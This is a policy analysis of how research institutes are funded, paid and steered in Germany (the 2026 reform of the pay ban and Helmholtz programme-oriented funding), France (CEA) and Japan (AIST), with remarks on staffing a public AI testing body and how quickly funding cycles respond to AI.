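The campaign to loosen the ban took several years. In November 2023 the research committee of the German parliament, the Bundestag, recommended rejecting a motion on the subject from the CDU/CSU, then in opposition. The governing parties, the SPD, the Greens and the FDP, voted against it. By February 2026 the Greens wanted the change as soon as possible. *Eine Modernisierungsagenda zur Entlastung der Wissenschaft und Forschung von kleinteiliger Bürokratie vorlegen*, a Green motion by Asar, Lübcke and colleagues, called for allowing pay above the scale in justified cases without individual permits. It also suggested help with the cost of caring for relatives and cheaper housing in expensive cities.

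The main problem concerned institutes outside the 11 listed organisations. Many do applied research for small and medium-sized companies and rely on a mix of state, federal and EU grants that changes from year to year. Whether the ban applied to them in a given year could depend on that mix. The Bundesrat's bill of July 2025 would have extended section 4 to every non-university research body that had received most of its money from public grants two years earlier.

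In March 2026, the federal government proposed a narrower change in Bundestag paper 21/4500, which would extend section 4 to non-profit research institutes that receive no federal institutional funding. These institutes compete for staff with the large research organisations but had to ask for exemptions one by one. The government argued that the change would let them recruit better people at no extra cost to the state.

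The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, objected that the bill left out some institutes that get substantial institutional funding from the federal government but aren't on the list. These institutes would have benefited from neither the old rule nor the new one. It wanted section 4 to cover all non-profit research institutes with substantial federal funding, whatever form that funding took.

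The Bundestag's committee partly solved this problem by adding four institutions to the list. According to bildungsklick's *Reform des Wissenschaftsfreiheitsgesetzes gebilligt*, these were a new centre for chemistry, a new centre for astrophysics, the Berlin Institute of Health, and a centre for research on higher education and science. The committee also allowed EU grants to fund extra pay where EU funding rules permit it. Only Die Linke voted against.

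The Bundestag passed the reform on 24 September 2026, and the Bundesrat approved it on 16 October. The law was due to take effect the day after its official publication. Baden-Württemberg's research minister, Petra Olschowski, says in dpa-AFX's *Forschungseinrichtungen dürfen Top-Forscher besser bezahlen* (2026) that about 150 institutes will benefit. These institutes no longer have to apply for individual exemptions, as bildungsklick's *Künftig mehr Spielraum bei Gehältern in der Forschung* (2026) explains, but the extra pay still can't come from German public money.

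Research institutes had lobbied for such a change. Bathen (2026) called the bill balanced and practical in *Schriftliche Stellungnahme*, a research association's statement welcoming it. This is plausible for institutes with many industrial clients, but the reform does much less for an institute whose only client is the state.

### The problem for an AI testing body

These rules would put a new federal body for testing AI models at a disadvantage. The Act would not cover it if it were a departmental institute. A separate body with federal institutional funding would be subject to the full ban until Parliament added it to the list. The four additions in 2026 show that this is possible, but listing would only allow the body to offer extra pay from permitted sources.

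The federal government could instead give a non-profit institute project funding, which would bring it under the new rule. However, the government defines a research institute for this purpose as one that can choose its methods freely and normally plans to publish its results. A testing body that keeps most of its findings secret might not qualify. One that publishes its methods and withholds only dangerous details probably would, but it would give up the security of institutional funding.

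If an AI testing body paid 40 specialists 80,000 euros a year more than the federal scale, it would need 3.2 million euros a year of money that the law lets it spend on such top-ups. A Helmholtz centre might earn this from industrial contracts, but the testing body's obvious customers are the companies whose models it tests.

Money from those companies would create a more personal conflict of interest than ordinary research funding does. If one developer funded most of the bonuses, the testers' pay would depend on its contract. A tester who reported a dangerous flaw might put her colleagues' income at risk. Even if nobody softened a report, outsiders would have good reason to doubt favourable reports.

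Other sources would be safer but less reliable. A foundation could donate the money, though donors may own shares in AI companies or hold strong views on how to regulate them. EU grants are tied to projects and to the EU's own salary rules. A compulsory fee that every developer paid regardless of the result would create less pressure than a voluntary contract, but it might not count as non-public money once a public body had collected it.

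If Germany wants such a body to pay competitive salaries, it will therefore probably have to use public money. It could allow this through individual exemptions, a collective agreement or a special law, like the one that gives the innovation agency SPRIND looser rules. The ban would be a poor reason to leave the work to companies, since the state would still pay their market salaries through the contract price.

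### One hire at three institutions

Suppose CEA, a Helmholtz centre and AIST all want to hire a senior machine-learning researcher who has an offer of 250,000 euros a year from an AI company. She would accept only slightly less to work for the state.

| | CEA | Helmholtz centre | AIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the offer | CEA's managers, under the company agreement | The centre's management | AIST's managers, under its published pay standards |
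| Money for the basic salary | State grant or external revenue | Institutional funding or project money | Operating grant or project money |
| Money for a higher salary | The same sources, if CEA can spare it | Permitted sources under section 4, or public money with an individual exemption | The same sources, if AIST can spare it |
| Main limit | Salary grid and employment ceiling | Ban on better pay | Comparison with the civil service |

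At CEA, her degree would largely determine her place on the salary grid. CEA could legally pay her more under the labour code, but a salary far above the grid would be hard to justify to colleagues doing the same job. CEA would also need a free post under its ceiling, unless a company covered her entire wage cost and she accepted a fixed-term job.

A Helmholtz centre could arrange the post more easily. If the federal scale gave her 100,000 euros a year, the centre would need another 150,000 to match the company's 250,000. The 18 centres earned an average of about 11 million euros from business in 2024, so an average centre could probably afford one such researcher if enough of that money were free. The extra pay for a team of 30 on the same terms would be 4.5 million a year, or about 40% of the average centre's business income. The centre might do better to offer her a joint professorship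 and a permanent job at a salary between the two figures.

AIST has the broadest legal freedom of the three to set pay. But a salary of 250,000 euros, about 40 million yen, would be nearly three times the highest that AIST discloses for its permanent researchers and well above its president's pay. AIST would have to defend the salary to METI and, without extra money, cut other spending to pay it.

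AIST could lower the cost with a cross-appointment. If she split her time equally between AIST and the company, AIST would have to pay her about 20 million yen a year to match the company's rate. That would still be more than AIST's highest disclosed researcher salary, and she couldn't credibly test her other employer's models.

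## How ministries steer CEA and AIST

Ministries limit whom CEA and AIST can hire and influence what those people work on. Most of their influence comes through written objectives and funding, and they seldom give instructions directly to a laboratory.

### Objectives, orders and money

In *steering by objectives*, a minister sets or negotiates what a body should achieve over several years, lets the body plan the work and checks the results. For example, in its 2021 to 2025 contract with CEA, the French state asked CEA to help organise a first-rate French industry for cleaning up and dismantling nuclear sites. The state left CEA mostly free to decide how.

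A direct order names a particular task, often with a deadline. In 2023 the state asked CEA and four other research bodies to propose programmes of high-risk research. This request came close to an order, but CEA designed its own programme, Audace!, with the universities of Grenoble and Paris-Saclay, and the state approved it at the end of the year.

Governments can also steer by changing a grant, earmarking part of it or limiting posts. This can undercut the objectives without anyone rewriting them. Hcéres warned that when budgets are tight, the state may ask CEA to postpone dismantling projects, as it had recently done.

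### CEA's contract with the state

CEA's *contract of objectives and performance* runs for five years. According to the French ministère de l’Enseignement supérieur et de la Recherche's *Le COP 2021-2025 du CEA en bref*, the 2021–2025 contract had seven strategic axes and four cross-cutting themes, including safety and good research practice. Tables of milestones and indicators let the ministries check progress. The contract also set objectives for CEA's internal culture, staff rules and digital tools.

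CEA prepared for the contract with a detailed review of its programmes in 2018 and 2019. Hcéres then evaluated CEA in 2020, and the contract started in 2021.

Every year since, CEA's managers have reviewed 16 groups of related civil activities and updated a plan for the next five years. They use the review and the plan in their annual discussion with the ministries, and the board votes on the resulting budget document in December. The administrator general then signs a one-year contract with each director, and the executive committee checks the milestones every month. The directors signed in mid-May in 2019, but by 2023 they were signing in early February.

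Hcéres evaluated CEA again at the end of the cycle and considered the ministries' expectations when choosing its questions. The October 2025 report contains 15 main recommendations but no overall grade. The committee found that CEA had responded effectively to the state's requests and had made more progress in science than in internal management and culture.

The report came out less than three months before the next contract was due to start, which left little time to use it. Hcéres expected the 2026–2030 contract to include CEA's plan to cut its carbon emissions by 25% between 2019 and 2030. It isn't clear whether CEA and the state have signed the contract.

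Five-year objectives are also less useful if the money can change every year. A research funding law passed in late 2020 gave CEA a better idea of its future grants, but Parliament still votes on them annually. The finance committee of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house, wants such contracts to include multi-year funding plans for public bodies that are especially important or in difficulty. In February 2026 it adopted its rapporteur's *Amendement N° CF34* (Mattei, 2026), which would oblige state operators to sign a contract and make its content public. But the committee's report also calls for the state to have the power to oppose operators' decisions, which would give operators less control over their own planning.

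Setting separate objectives for each body doesn't prevent duplication. CEA and IFP Énergies nouvelles, which used to work on oil and gas, both answer to the energy minister. Over about 15 years both moved into renewable energy, following strategies that the state wanted and approved. Their work now partly overlaps, and relations between them were difficult until their managers began to coordinate more closely.

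### Four ministries and an 18-member board

The ministers for energy, research, industry and defence supervise CEA. The prime minister also sends the administrator general a mission letter, and the president can consult her on nuclear policy, as Hcéres noted in its earlier evaluation. The president chairs the Nuclear Policy Council, which sets the main lines of French nuclear policy and has been especially active since 2023. Its members include the four ministers and the administrator general. On nuclear questions, CEA's most important instructions therefore probably come from above the ministries.

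CEA's board has seven representatives of the state, five outside experts and six staff members. The administrator general, who runs CEA, is one of the seven state representatives and chairs the board. She therefore leads the meetings that approve CEA's budget, its contract with the state and its annual programme of work.

If everyone attends, the experts and staff on CEA's board could outvote the state's representatives by 11 to seven. This seems unlikely, because CEA's management and the ministries prepare every major decision together before the board meets. The outside members told Hcéres that they knew this. They were satisfied with the documents and answers they received, and did not see the board as a rubber stamp.

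Some preparation is sensible, since a ministry might otherwise reject a budget on the day of the vote. But if the ministries have already agreed on a strategy, an outside expert can do little more than ask questions about it. Hcéres recommended involving board members more in strategic decisions. It also suggested that they discuss cybersecurity and AI, much as they already review nuclear safety every year.

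### Three subsidies for one research body

CEA's main state grant for the civil research that Hcéres evaluated was 1.11 billion euros in 2023, paid as three subsidies. The research and energy ministries pay most of it, and the defence ministry pays a smaller amount for research with both civil and military uses. The industry ministry helps supervise CEA but doesn't contribute to this grant.

Hcéres saw good reasons to keep separate funds for weapons, dismantling and ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in southern France. It was surprised by the other divisions in CEA's funding and recommended merging the three subsidies. CEA increasingly combines its fields and already has a single employment ceiling for all its civil work. Many other research bodies with several supervising ministries receive one subsidy.

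If CEA wanted to move 5 million euros from battery research to computing, and the battery money came from the energy ministry, that ministry would have a reason to object, even if the change was good for CEA as a whole. A merged subsidy would make such a move easier. The energy ministry might therefore resist a merger, since it would find it harder to show what its money had bought.

### The High Commissioner and the scientific council

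The High Commissioner for Atomic Energy used to advise both the government and CEA's administrator general. A reform in 2023 and 2024 ended the second role and attached the post to the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which works for the prime minister. One aim was to clarify who is responsible for CEA's strategy.

The change seems reasonable. The administrator general no longer has a second senior figure at CEA with separate access to the government, and ministers get scientific advice from someone less attached to CEA. But CEA's managers have lost an adviser with enough standing to disagree with them.

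The separation was incomplete at the time of the Hcéres evaluation, because the High Commissioner still chaired CEA's scientific council. Hcéres considered that job unsuitable for someone the government appoints as its own adviser. The council had 24 appointed members, none of them an international expert, and discussed only one subject a year. Hcéres recommended changing the council's membership and role.

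CEA gets better outside advice at the directorate level. Each of its four operational directorates, including the military one, has its own scientific council. Hcéres found that these councils generally worked well and brought in scientists from abroad.

### AIST's seven-year objectives

AIST answers mainly to METI, the economy ministry. The minister sets AIST's objectives for each multi-year period, and AIST responds with a plan for the whole period and another for each year. The current seven-year period, AIST's sixth, runs from April 2025 to March 2032.

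METI began preparing for AIST's sixth period seven months before the fifth ended. On 29 August 2024 it sent the cabinet-level science council its evaluation of AIST's expected results for the fifth period, and a review of AIST's work and organisation followed the next day. On 23 December the council accepted both in an opinion published by the Cabinet Office, but asked for stronger action against information leaks. Because of this early start, the minister had to judge the fifth period's last year before it was over, but could use the findings in the new objectives.

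METI's draft divides AIST's objectives into three main groups: producing world-class research and getting it into use, supporting innovation by companies and universities, and running a competitive institute. The second group includes work on standards and geological information, as well as following technological developments and helping the government make policy.

In response, AIST chose to work on three social problems: limits on energy and resources, an ageing population, and resilience to disasters. It set up seven research centres that combine different fields to address them. AIST's published targets for the period are mostly directions, such as more and better joint research with companies, more valuable start-ups, and world-class measurement standards, with no set number of start-ups or geological maps to reach by 2032. This leaves room for new technology but makes it harder to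 judge whether AIST has succeeded. METI adopted its detailed guidelines for grading AIST on 30 May 2025, two months after the period began.

The minister who sets AIST's tasks and grades its results also appoints its president and the two auditors who check its management. AIST has a board with outside members, which met nine times in fiscal 2024. METI has no equivalent of the French ministries' seats on CEA's board, but the minister's powers leave it little need for them.

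### The grade for fiscal 2023

METI grades AIST every year on a scale from S (the best) to D, where B means AIST has met its objectives. For fiscal 2023, METI heard from AIST's president and auditors, companies that work with AIST, and the outside research council before giving an overall B.

| Part of the evaluation | Fiscal 2022 | Fiscal 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Research on social problems | B | A |
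| Bringing research into industry | B | B |
| Support for the innovation system | B | A |
| Leadership of the institute | B | A |
| Efficiency | B | B |
| Finances | B | B |
| Other operations, including security and integrity | B | C |
| **Overall** | **B** | **B** |

The C grade followed a leak of information and two cases of research misconduct, all of which came to light that year. METI told AIST to prevent further incidents and to work out how it would handle Japan's new security clearances. It also wanted AIST to develop a more sophisticated patent strategy and to keep planning for buildings more than 40 years old.

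AIST opened a channel for staff to take concerns about management directly to the auditors. In July 2025 it gave its new research security division responsibility for risk management as well. The grade probably added pressure but didn't start the reforms, since METI had already credited AIST with cooperating quickly and tightening its controls.

The overall grade is not very informative. It was the same as in the previous two years, even though AIST improved in three areas and did worse in one. Between fiscal 2020 and 2023, AIST's annual output of research papers fell by 24%, from 2,460 to 1,873, while its external funding, including money from companies, rose by 69% to 61.6 billion yen. These changes fit METI's objectives, which put great weight on getting research into use, but the figures can't show that the objectives caused them.

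Hcéres assesses CEA more fully and independently than METI assesses AIST, but only about once every five years. METI can react to a problem much sooner. However, it grades AIST against objectives it wrote itself, so it has little reason to conclude that the objectives were wrong.

### When the evidence doesn't suit the minister

Suppose the French energy minister wants CEA to confirm by Friday that a part used in old reactors will be safe for another ten years. CEA's simulations suggest the part may crack, and its engineers need three more months to be sure.

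CEA can hardly refuse to study the question, because the Research Code requires it to follow government directives in carrying out its missions. But being told to study a part doesn't oblige CEA to find it safe. CEA's contract also committed it to exemplary scientific integrity, so an engineer would have good grounds for refusing to change her results. If CEA dismissed her for refusing, she could go to a labour tribunal, but she would have less protection if her managers gave the next project to someone else.

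The administrator general is more exposed to pressure than the engineer. The government appointed her, and she negotiates CEA's budget with the ministry that wants the answer. Because the energy ministry pays its own subsidy, it can put pressure on CEA without persuading the other three ministries. A merged subsidy would make this harder. The board is unlikely to meet before Friday, and the scientific council takes only one subject a year, so it won't help either.

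The best protection probably comes from outside CEA. The other supervising ministers may object because they also depend on CEA's credibility. The High Commissioner can give the government a second opinion without answering to CEA's management. France's nuclear safety authority, ASNR, is separate from CEA and inspects its 32 nuclear installations, so a convenient statement from CEA wouldn't replace the regulator's judgement.

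Suppose Japan's METI minister wants AIST to declare a fault near a factory site inactive, but AIST's geologists have found signs of recent movement. The minister can point out that AIST's objectives include helping with policymaking. But a geologist who altered the data to please him would be guilty of research misconduct, and AIST would have to investigate any allegation. Geologists also have to register their research notes and have a supervisor examine them, which makes it harder to change the evidence later unnoticed.

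A minister who wanted to punish AIST with a bad grade would first have to hear the research council, whose members could say that AIST had done its job properly. The council only advises, so the minister could still give the grade, but doing so would go against the recorded opinion of outside scientists.

The geologist has fewer options if AIST's president gives in. A committee investigates misconduct, but it reports to the president. The new channel to the auditors bypasses the president, but the minister appoints the auditors and receives their annual report. The channel should therefore work better against a president who hides a result than against a minister who wants it hidden. If the geologist goes to a newspaper instead, she may break her duty of confidentiality.

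These integrity rules mostly deal with false data, which ministers rarely need. The minister could quote the geologists' most favourable figure without the uncertainty, or announce a decision before they have finished. Neither would break the rules, which bind only the scientists and their managers. It would then be up to the president of AIST, or the administrator general of CEA, to correct the minister in public, and each would have to ask the same ministry for next year's grant a few months later.

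## Programme-oriented funding and strategic evaluation in the Helmholtz Association

French and Japanese ministries set objectives for CEA and AIST as whole institutions. In Germany, the federal and state governments set them for research fields, which several Helmholtz centres usually share. Panels of outside scientists advise on how much money each part of the research should get. Under this system, called *programme-oriented funding*, the centres plan joint programmes that compete for seven years of institutional funding at a time. The current period runs from 2021 to 2027, and in 2026 panels evaluated programmes for 2028 to 2034.

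### From centres to programmes

Before the Association's refounding in 2001, governments funded each centre as an institution. The centres had developed separately, and none had ever closed, according to *Empfehlungen zur Weiterentwicklung der Programmorientierten Förderung der Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft* (2015), a review by the Wissenschaftsrat, the council that advises German governments on science. A centre could therefore expect its funding to continue whether or not its research still mattered, and had little reason to work with the others.

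In the 1990s, critics wanted less duplication between centres and research that was more useful to industry. A 1995 proposal would have made the more applied centres compete for project money in a "research market" with temporary institutes. Reformers also considered replacing the independent centres with a single holding organisation, or moving health research into a separate body like the US National Institutes of Health. Joint programmes were a milder reform, and the centres and their host states would probably not have agreed to anything that ended the centres' legal independence.

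The Helmholtz Association's *Program-Oriented Funding* says that the Association invests in programmes across centres and not in individual institutions. This is slightly misleading, because the ministries still pay each centre separately, but the reform changed how they work out the amount. Each of the six research fields is divided into programmes, and each programme into *topics*, to which one or more centres contribute. A centre's grant is roughly the sum of its shares in all these topics, plus money for large facilities. In the period that began in 2014–2015, for example, the Jülich centre took part in 16 programmes in four fields.

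Helmholtz programmes are much larger than ordinary funded projects and usually last longer. They can pay for permanent staff, which is hard to do with a three-year project grant. The centres accept common goals and regular outside reviews in return for several years of fairly predictable funding.

### The steps of the cycle

The dates from the last cycle, most of them in Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft's *programmorientierte Förderung*, a summary of its results, show how long the preparation takes.

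| Step | Who does the work | Dates for the 2021–2027 period |
|---|---|---|
| Strategies for the research fields | Helmholtz centres | June 2016 to June 2017 |
| Scientific evaluation | 34 international panels | October 2017 to April 2018 |
| Research policy objectives and programme proposals | Governments and centres | By May 2019 |
| Strategic evaluation | Six international panels | September 2019 to January 2020 |
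| Funding recommendation | Helmholtz Senate | Due by May 2020 |
| Start of funding | Federal and state governments | 1 January 2021 |

The cycle for 2028 to 2034 follows the same steps. The Senate confirmed the cycle's rules in October 2022. *Outlook Towards PoF V*, a presentation by Heinemann and Engel for the Matter field, reproduces the most important parts.

The scientific evaluation mostly assesses past work. A panel of normally no more than 20 people visits a centre and grades its research against international competitors. The panel also grades any large facilities the centre runs for outside users and the centre's contribution to the current programmes. The reviewers then consider, without grading it, what the centre could contribute to the field's future strategy. Some reviewers sit on several panels so that an "excellent" means about the same at each centre. About 600 experts from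 27 countries took part in the last cycle.

The funders' committee, in which the federal and state governments sit, adopts research policy objectives for each field after long discussions with the centres. The Wissenschaftsrat complained in 2015 that these objectives listed topics to strengthen but almost none to reduce. The one clear exception was a limit on nuclear fusion spending. In November 2023 the funders' committee concluded that the objectives still had too little influence. It asked the Association to make them concrete and measurable and to track progress during the funding period. It also wanted reviewers to give more weight to whether a proposed programme would achieve them.

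For the programme proposals, each centre's management assigns its existing staff and money to the future programmes. Setting these *starting values* is probably a centre's most important decision in the cycle, since later steps mostly adjust them by a few percent a year. The decision can also be tactical. Before the second funding period, governments planned different growth rates for the six fields, so centres had a reason to describe their work as belonging to a field that would grow quickly.

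In the strategic evaluation, one panel for each field compares the proposed programmes. It grades their goals, the competence of the scientists, and the work plan with its staff and budget. If the panel disagrees with the earlier scientific evaluation about research quality, it has to explain why. It can propose moving initial funding between topics or to a new initiative, but not from one centre to another. It then puts each topic into one of three categories, which determine how the topic's funding grows.

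The table shows what this would mean for a topic that starts with 20 million euros, if the budget of its field grows by 3% a year and outstanding and very good topics start with equal shares of the money.

| Rating | Yearly change | Funding after seven increases |
|---|---|---|
| A: outstanding on all three criteria | Above the field's rate, here 4.5% | €27.2 million |
| B: very good | About half the field's rate, here 1.5% | €22.2 million |
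| C: weaker | No growth, or a cut | €20 million or less |

Inflation makes these differences larger than they look. At 2% a year, the A topic could buy about 18% more after seven years, the B topic about 3% less despite its "very good" rating, and a C topic without growth about 13% less.

In earlier cycles, the Association's president turned the panels' advice into a funding proposal, on which the Senate based its recommendation to the governments. The governments hold or appoint members to most of the Senate's seats, so the recommendation is unlikely to surprise them. They make the final decision and convert the programme sums into a grant for each centre, subject to the parliaments' annual budgets.

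### Large facilities for outside users

Part of the funding pays for machines used mainly by outside researchers. A university biologist might spend three days studying a protein at PETRA III, an X-ray source at DESY in Hamburg, while DESY's staff keep the beam running. The staff's own publications would be a poor measure of this service. Cutting the budget might save very little and leave an expensive machine idle for part of the year.

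The Association separates the centres' own research (performance category I) from large user facilities (category II). Under the rules introduced for the third period, which began in 2014–2015, a facility belongs in category II if scientists from outside Helmholtz account for clearly more than half of its use, an outside committee selects its users, and it costs at least 5 million euros a year to run. Some large machines did not meet these conditions. The Wissenschaftsrat noted in 2015 that Jülich's supercomputers and the German Aerospace Center's wind tunnels counted as the centres' own research.

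Heinemann and Engel list 11 such facilities or groups of facilities in the Matter field. Together they cost about 259 million euros a year, with individual costs ranging from 5.5 million for a group of ion-beam facilities at GSI to 85 million for PETRA III. At the Association's four accelerator-based light sources, outside users make 7,600 of the 9,100 visits each year.

Panels also review these facilities, but the funding rules differ. Under the rules for the third period, a facility received its planned costs in full, but no extra money even for an outstanding rating. If costs rose unexpectedly, the centre had to cover the increase first, then the other centres in the field, and finally the whole Association. This discouraged centres from underestimating their costs and gave the other centres a reason to check the estimates.

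Because of the separation, ratings also affect only part of the total funding. In the third period, one programme in the Matter field had about 2.4 billion euros for five years. About 2.1 billion of that was for large facilities, and about 0.3 billion was for research whose funding could rise or fall with its rating.

### The 2026 evaluations

The panel for the Information field, which covers computing, brain research and materials, met from 16 to 19 June 2026. Helmholtz Information's *Strategic Evaluation* lists the panel's ten members, including its chair, Antoine Petit of France's CNRS. Seven came from institutions outside Germany: three in Switzerland, two in France and two in the United States. Most worked at universities or public research institutes, but one came from IBM Research in Zurich and one from the drug-discovery company Evotec. Another member, Christine Noiville, came from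 an institute for law and philosophy at the Sorbonne.

Officials from the federal research ministry and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia, which fund the research, also took part, as did the Association's president, Martin Keller, and two leaders of the German Physical Society. This lets the governments hear the panel's criticism directly, but reviewers may speak less freely in front of the funders.

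The field proposed three programmes with five topics each:

- *Transforming Information Processing* covers computers, software, simulation and security.
- *Biological and Artificial Intelligence* covers brains, neural networks and biotechnology.
- *Information-Driven Materials Systems Discovery* covers new materials and quantum effects.

The current period also has three programmes in this field, on digital technology, natural and artificial information processing, and materials. The proposal therefore seems to continue the existing structure with more emphasis on AI. Several topics use AI or provide computing power for it, but no topic title refers to testing frontier models. No panel member came from a leading developer of such models. That membership is reasonable for a panel that also has to judge brain maps and battery materials, but it suggests that a review this broad can't examine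 frontier AI in much depth.

Helmholtz Information lists the participants and proposals but gives no grades. Helmholtz Energy (2026) reports that its panel met for three days and made valuable recommendations, but does not say what they were. More than 100 leading scientists and directors from five centres took part. The new period starts in January 2028, so the Senate and the governments have about a year and a half after the June evaluation to agree on funding.

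### How far ratings moved money

In 2005, after the first evaluations, the federal audit office complained that it could find no significant shift of money between centres. Ten years later, the Wissenschaftsrat still described the sums moved between programmes because of ratings as small in percentage terms, and said that many Helmholtz scientists seemed to regard the process as a continuation of ordinary institutional funding.

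Between 2005 and 2018, the programme budget was due to grow by 48% after inflation, from 1.65 to 2.45 billion euros. No centre would receive less in 2018 than in 2005. The German Aerospace Center made the clearest gain, with its share rising from 13.1% to 15.5%. The Wissenschaftsrat suspected that this rise was related to the centre's move to another federal ministry, so the figures don't show that better ratings caused it.

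Growth made the reform easier to accept, because a poorly rated topic could fall behind without a centre having to dismiss anyone. But it also let everyone avoid harder choices. A rule capping each centre's job losses from poor ratings at 5% of staff a year had never been applied by 2015.

By the third period, reviewers had almost stopped using the lower four of the seven grades, which left the Senate little basis for moving money. The research may have deserved its high grades, since the centres had already been through two rounds of review. Reviewers may also be reluctant to harm colleagues whose facilities they use.

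The Association tried several ways to create more competition. For the first period, it let programmes apply for 10% more than the available budget, but federal money was tight and all of them took cuts, which discouraged the scientists. For the second period, it invited extra proposals for additional money, and these distracted reviewers from the main programmes. For the third, the Senate set different growth rates only after the reviews. The current categories make this method more explicit.

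The results for 2021 to 2027 were again very favourable, and panels praised all six fields. The Helmholtz Association published the panels' main recommendations but not how much funding each programme gained or lost.

### Effort, caution and the Association's reply

Critics argue that the process takes too much work for such small changes. Its direct costs are low. The Association's head office spent about 1.8 million euros on reviews for the third period, or 14 cents for every 1,000 euros of the funding they covered. That sum paid for 432 reviewers, three quarters of them from abroad, but doesn't cover the time of the ministries or of the scientists who wrote the proposals. The proposals grew from about 100 pages per programme in the first period to about 200 in the third. A three-day evaluation with 100 participants, like the one in the Energy field in 2026, takes 300 working days, not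 counting preparation.

The process also seems to favour established research. About two thirds of the 30 programmes in the third period had existed since the beginning, though some had been merged or renamed. Cooperation, one of the reform's main aims, didn't clearly improve. Nine of the 30 programmes involved only one centre, and the number of other centres that the average centre shared a programme with fell from 5.6 to 4.9 over the three periods.

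The Association's best reply is that ratings can change what a centre does without moving its money elsewhere. Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft (2010), a review of the system's first decade, gives several examples. Jülich closed a research reactor on reviewers' advice and moved its neutron research to other facilities. A biotechnology centre in Braunschweig gave up its other programmes to concentrate on infectious diseases. Two programmes on nanotechnology and microsystems merged within a year, much faster than reviewers had asked.

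These changes are substantial, and most of them would not appear in a table of each centre's budget. But the Association chose the examples itself, and some of the old reactors might have closed without a review. The change at the infection centre is more convincing, because management gave up existing work to fill a gap in the Association's health research.

There is also a case for keeping funding changes small. A centre that could lose a fifth of its grant after one bad review would hesitate to hire permanent staff or build a machine that takes ten years to finish. Some programme leaders told the Wissenschaftsrat that reputation motivated them to do well more than money did. If that is generally true, a modest financial penalty may be enough.

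The Wissenschaftsrat wanted reviews to have a noticeable effect on programme budgets, even if this moved money between centres. It also recommended reviewing past work separately from future plans and lengthening each funding period from five to seven years. The Association adopted both recommendations. However, starting funds cannot be moved between centres, which limits the competition the Wissenschaftsrat had in mind. Ratings can still change the centres' shares of funding through different growth rates, but only gradually.

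### Is the cycle fast enough for AI?

Funding starts about 18 months after the June 2026 evaluation. The programmes run until the end of 2034, eight and a half years after the panel met. If developers replace their leading AI models every six months, about 17 generations will appear in that time.

The panels finished evaluating the Helmholtz programmes for 2021 to 2027 in January 2020. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, less than two years after those programmes began. The first full set of programmes that the centres could plan with ChatGPT in mind starts in January 2028, more than five years after its release.

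The centres could still work on generative AI during those years. A programme on information processing is broad enough for a team to change its methods, and a centre can hire different people when staff leave. The cycle mainly fixes how money is divided between topics. A small team can therefore react quickly, but multiplying the AI budget by five is much harder when half of that money would have to come from materials research.

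The Senate can use annual progress reports on research and costs to recommend changes to a programme's plans and funding during the period. But it had limited means of enforcing its recommendations, at least when the Wissenschaftsrat examined the system.

Reviewers had noticed the problem before ChatGPT was released. The 2019–2020 panel advised the Information field to look constantly for new opportunities so that it could react faster to current developments, and gave the Matter field similar advice. Reviewers also asked the Association to keep enough room for *blue-sky research*, work on new ideas without a fixed goal.

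A seven-year cycle suits many other Helmholtz tasks quite well. DESY's planned upgrade of PETRA III, for example, is due to be built from 2026 to 2032 at an estimated cost of 1.37 billion euros, and its engineers would gain little from a new strategy every year. The same timetable also applies to AI, which it suits less well.

### Money for faster decisions

The largest reserve of flexible money is in the centres' own budgets. When the Association introduced programme-oriented funding, it let each centre use 20% of its programme money for new topics and its own development. Centres had to justify only larger departures from the Senate's recommendation. The rule excluded money for large user facilities, so a centre such as DESY had relatively little freedom. In 2013 the flexible money came to about 310 million euros across the Association.

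A centre with 100 million euros for its own research could in principle move 20 million into AI without waiting for the next cycle, but much of that money already pays salaries. The Wissenschaftsrat examined a sample of centres and found that they seemed to use the money more to strengthen existing programmes than to start different work. Before the rules on large facilities changed, some of it also went on rising costs such as fuel for research ships.

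The president has a separate reserve, the *Initiative and Networking Fund*. Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft (2016) describes it as a strategic instrument for responding quickly and flexibly to new challenges. Its budget grew from 25 million euros in 2005 to 85 million in 2014, about 3% of the centres' institutional funding. Centres compete for the money and usually have to add at least 50% from their own funds, so a grant also influences how they spend part of their flexible budget.

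The fund can react to events during a funding period. During the Covid-19 pandemic, it offered up to three research consortia as much as 6 million euros each for three to five years (Helmholtz-Gemeinschaft, 2020). The programmes for 2021 to 2027 had already undergone strategic evaluation, so the fund could support research that the programme planners could hardly have foreseen.

Research fields can also have their own reserves. The Matter field has an Innovation Pool and is setting up teams of specialists to watch for new developments and propose projects, which typically last four years. This puts decisions closer to the scientists who know the subject, while the president's fund is better suited to work that spans several fields.

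A grant of 6 million euros over four years would pay for about 15 AI researchers at 100,000 euros each per year, with nothing left for computing. Centre directors told the Wissenschaftsrat that they sometimes couldn't continue work supported by the fund after its money ran out. To continue after the grant ended, a successful AI team would therefore need either flexible money from a centre or a place in the next set of programmes.

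## The mix of mission and open research in Germany and at AIST

The Helmholtz centres do only part of Germany's publicly funded research. Other organisations specialise in basic science or in work for companies, and ministries have their own institutes. AIST does nearly all of these kinds of work within one institute.

### Missions, open questions and contracts

The state needs mission research, so it continues whether or not anyone would buy the results. When the Shinmoedake volcano in southern Japan erupted in 2025, AIST carried out an emergency survey and quickly published the findings. No customer had ordered the survey, but AIST's geologists had little choice about doing it.

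In open research, by contrast, a scientist's own interest is enough reason to start a project. Motonari Shibakami, also at AIST, began making materials from the single-celled alga Euglena in 2010, partly because nobody else was doing it.

In *contract research*, a customer pays an institute to answer a question. For example, a car maker might ask why its new battery loses capacity in cold weather. The customer usually wants the answer by a certain date and may want to keep it from competitors. Customers can also be public bodies, so contract research sometimes overlaps with mission research.

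German law extends scientific freedom to mission research as well as open research. Under the definition in the federal government's bill on research pay, which follows a 2008 ruling of the Federal Labour Court, others may set a research institute's questions but not its methods. A state can therefore tell a laboratory what to study and still treat it as a research institute.

### Four organisations with different jobs

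The Max Planck Society does basic research in 85 institutes, in the natural sciences, social sciences and humanities. It builds its departments around directors, whom it chooses for their scientific record and leaves largely free to pick their questions and staff. When a director retires, the Society can close the department or appoint someone in a different field, which lets it move into new subjects. But a ministry can't easily get a director to drop her work and answer an urgent question.

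The Max Planck Society's funding supports this freedom. The Society received 2.21 billion euros in institutional grants in 2025, according to its *Jahresabschluss* (annual accounts). It earned only 10.8 million euros from research, development and the use of its facilities, so most directors don't have to please paying customers.

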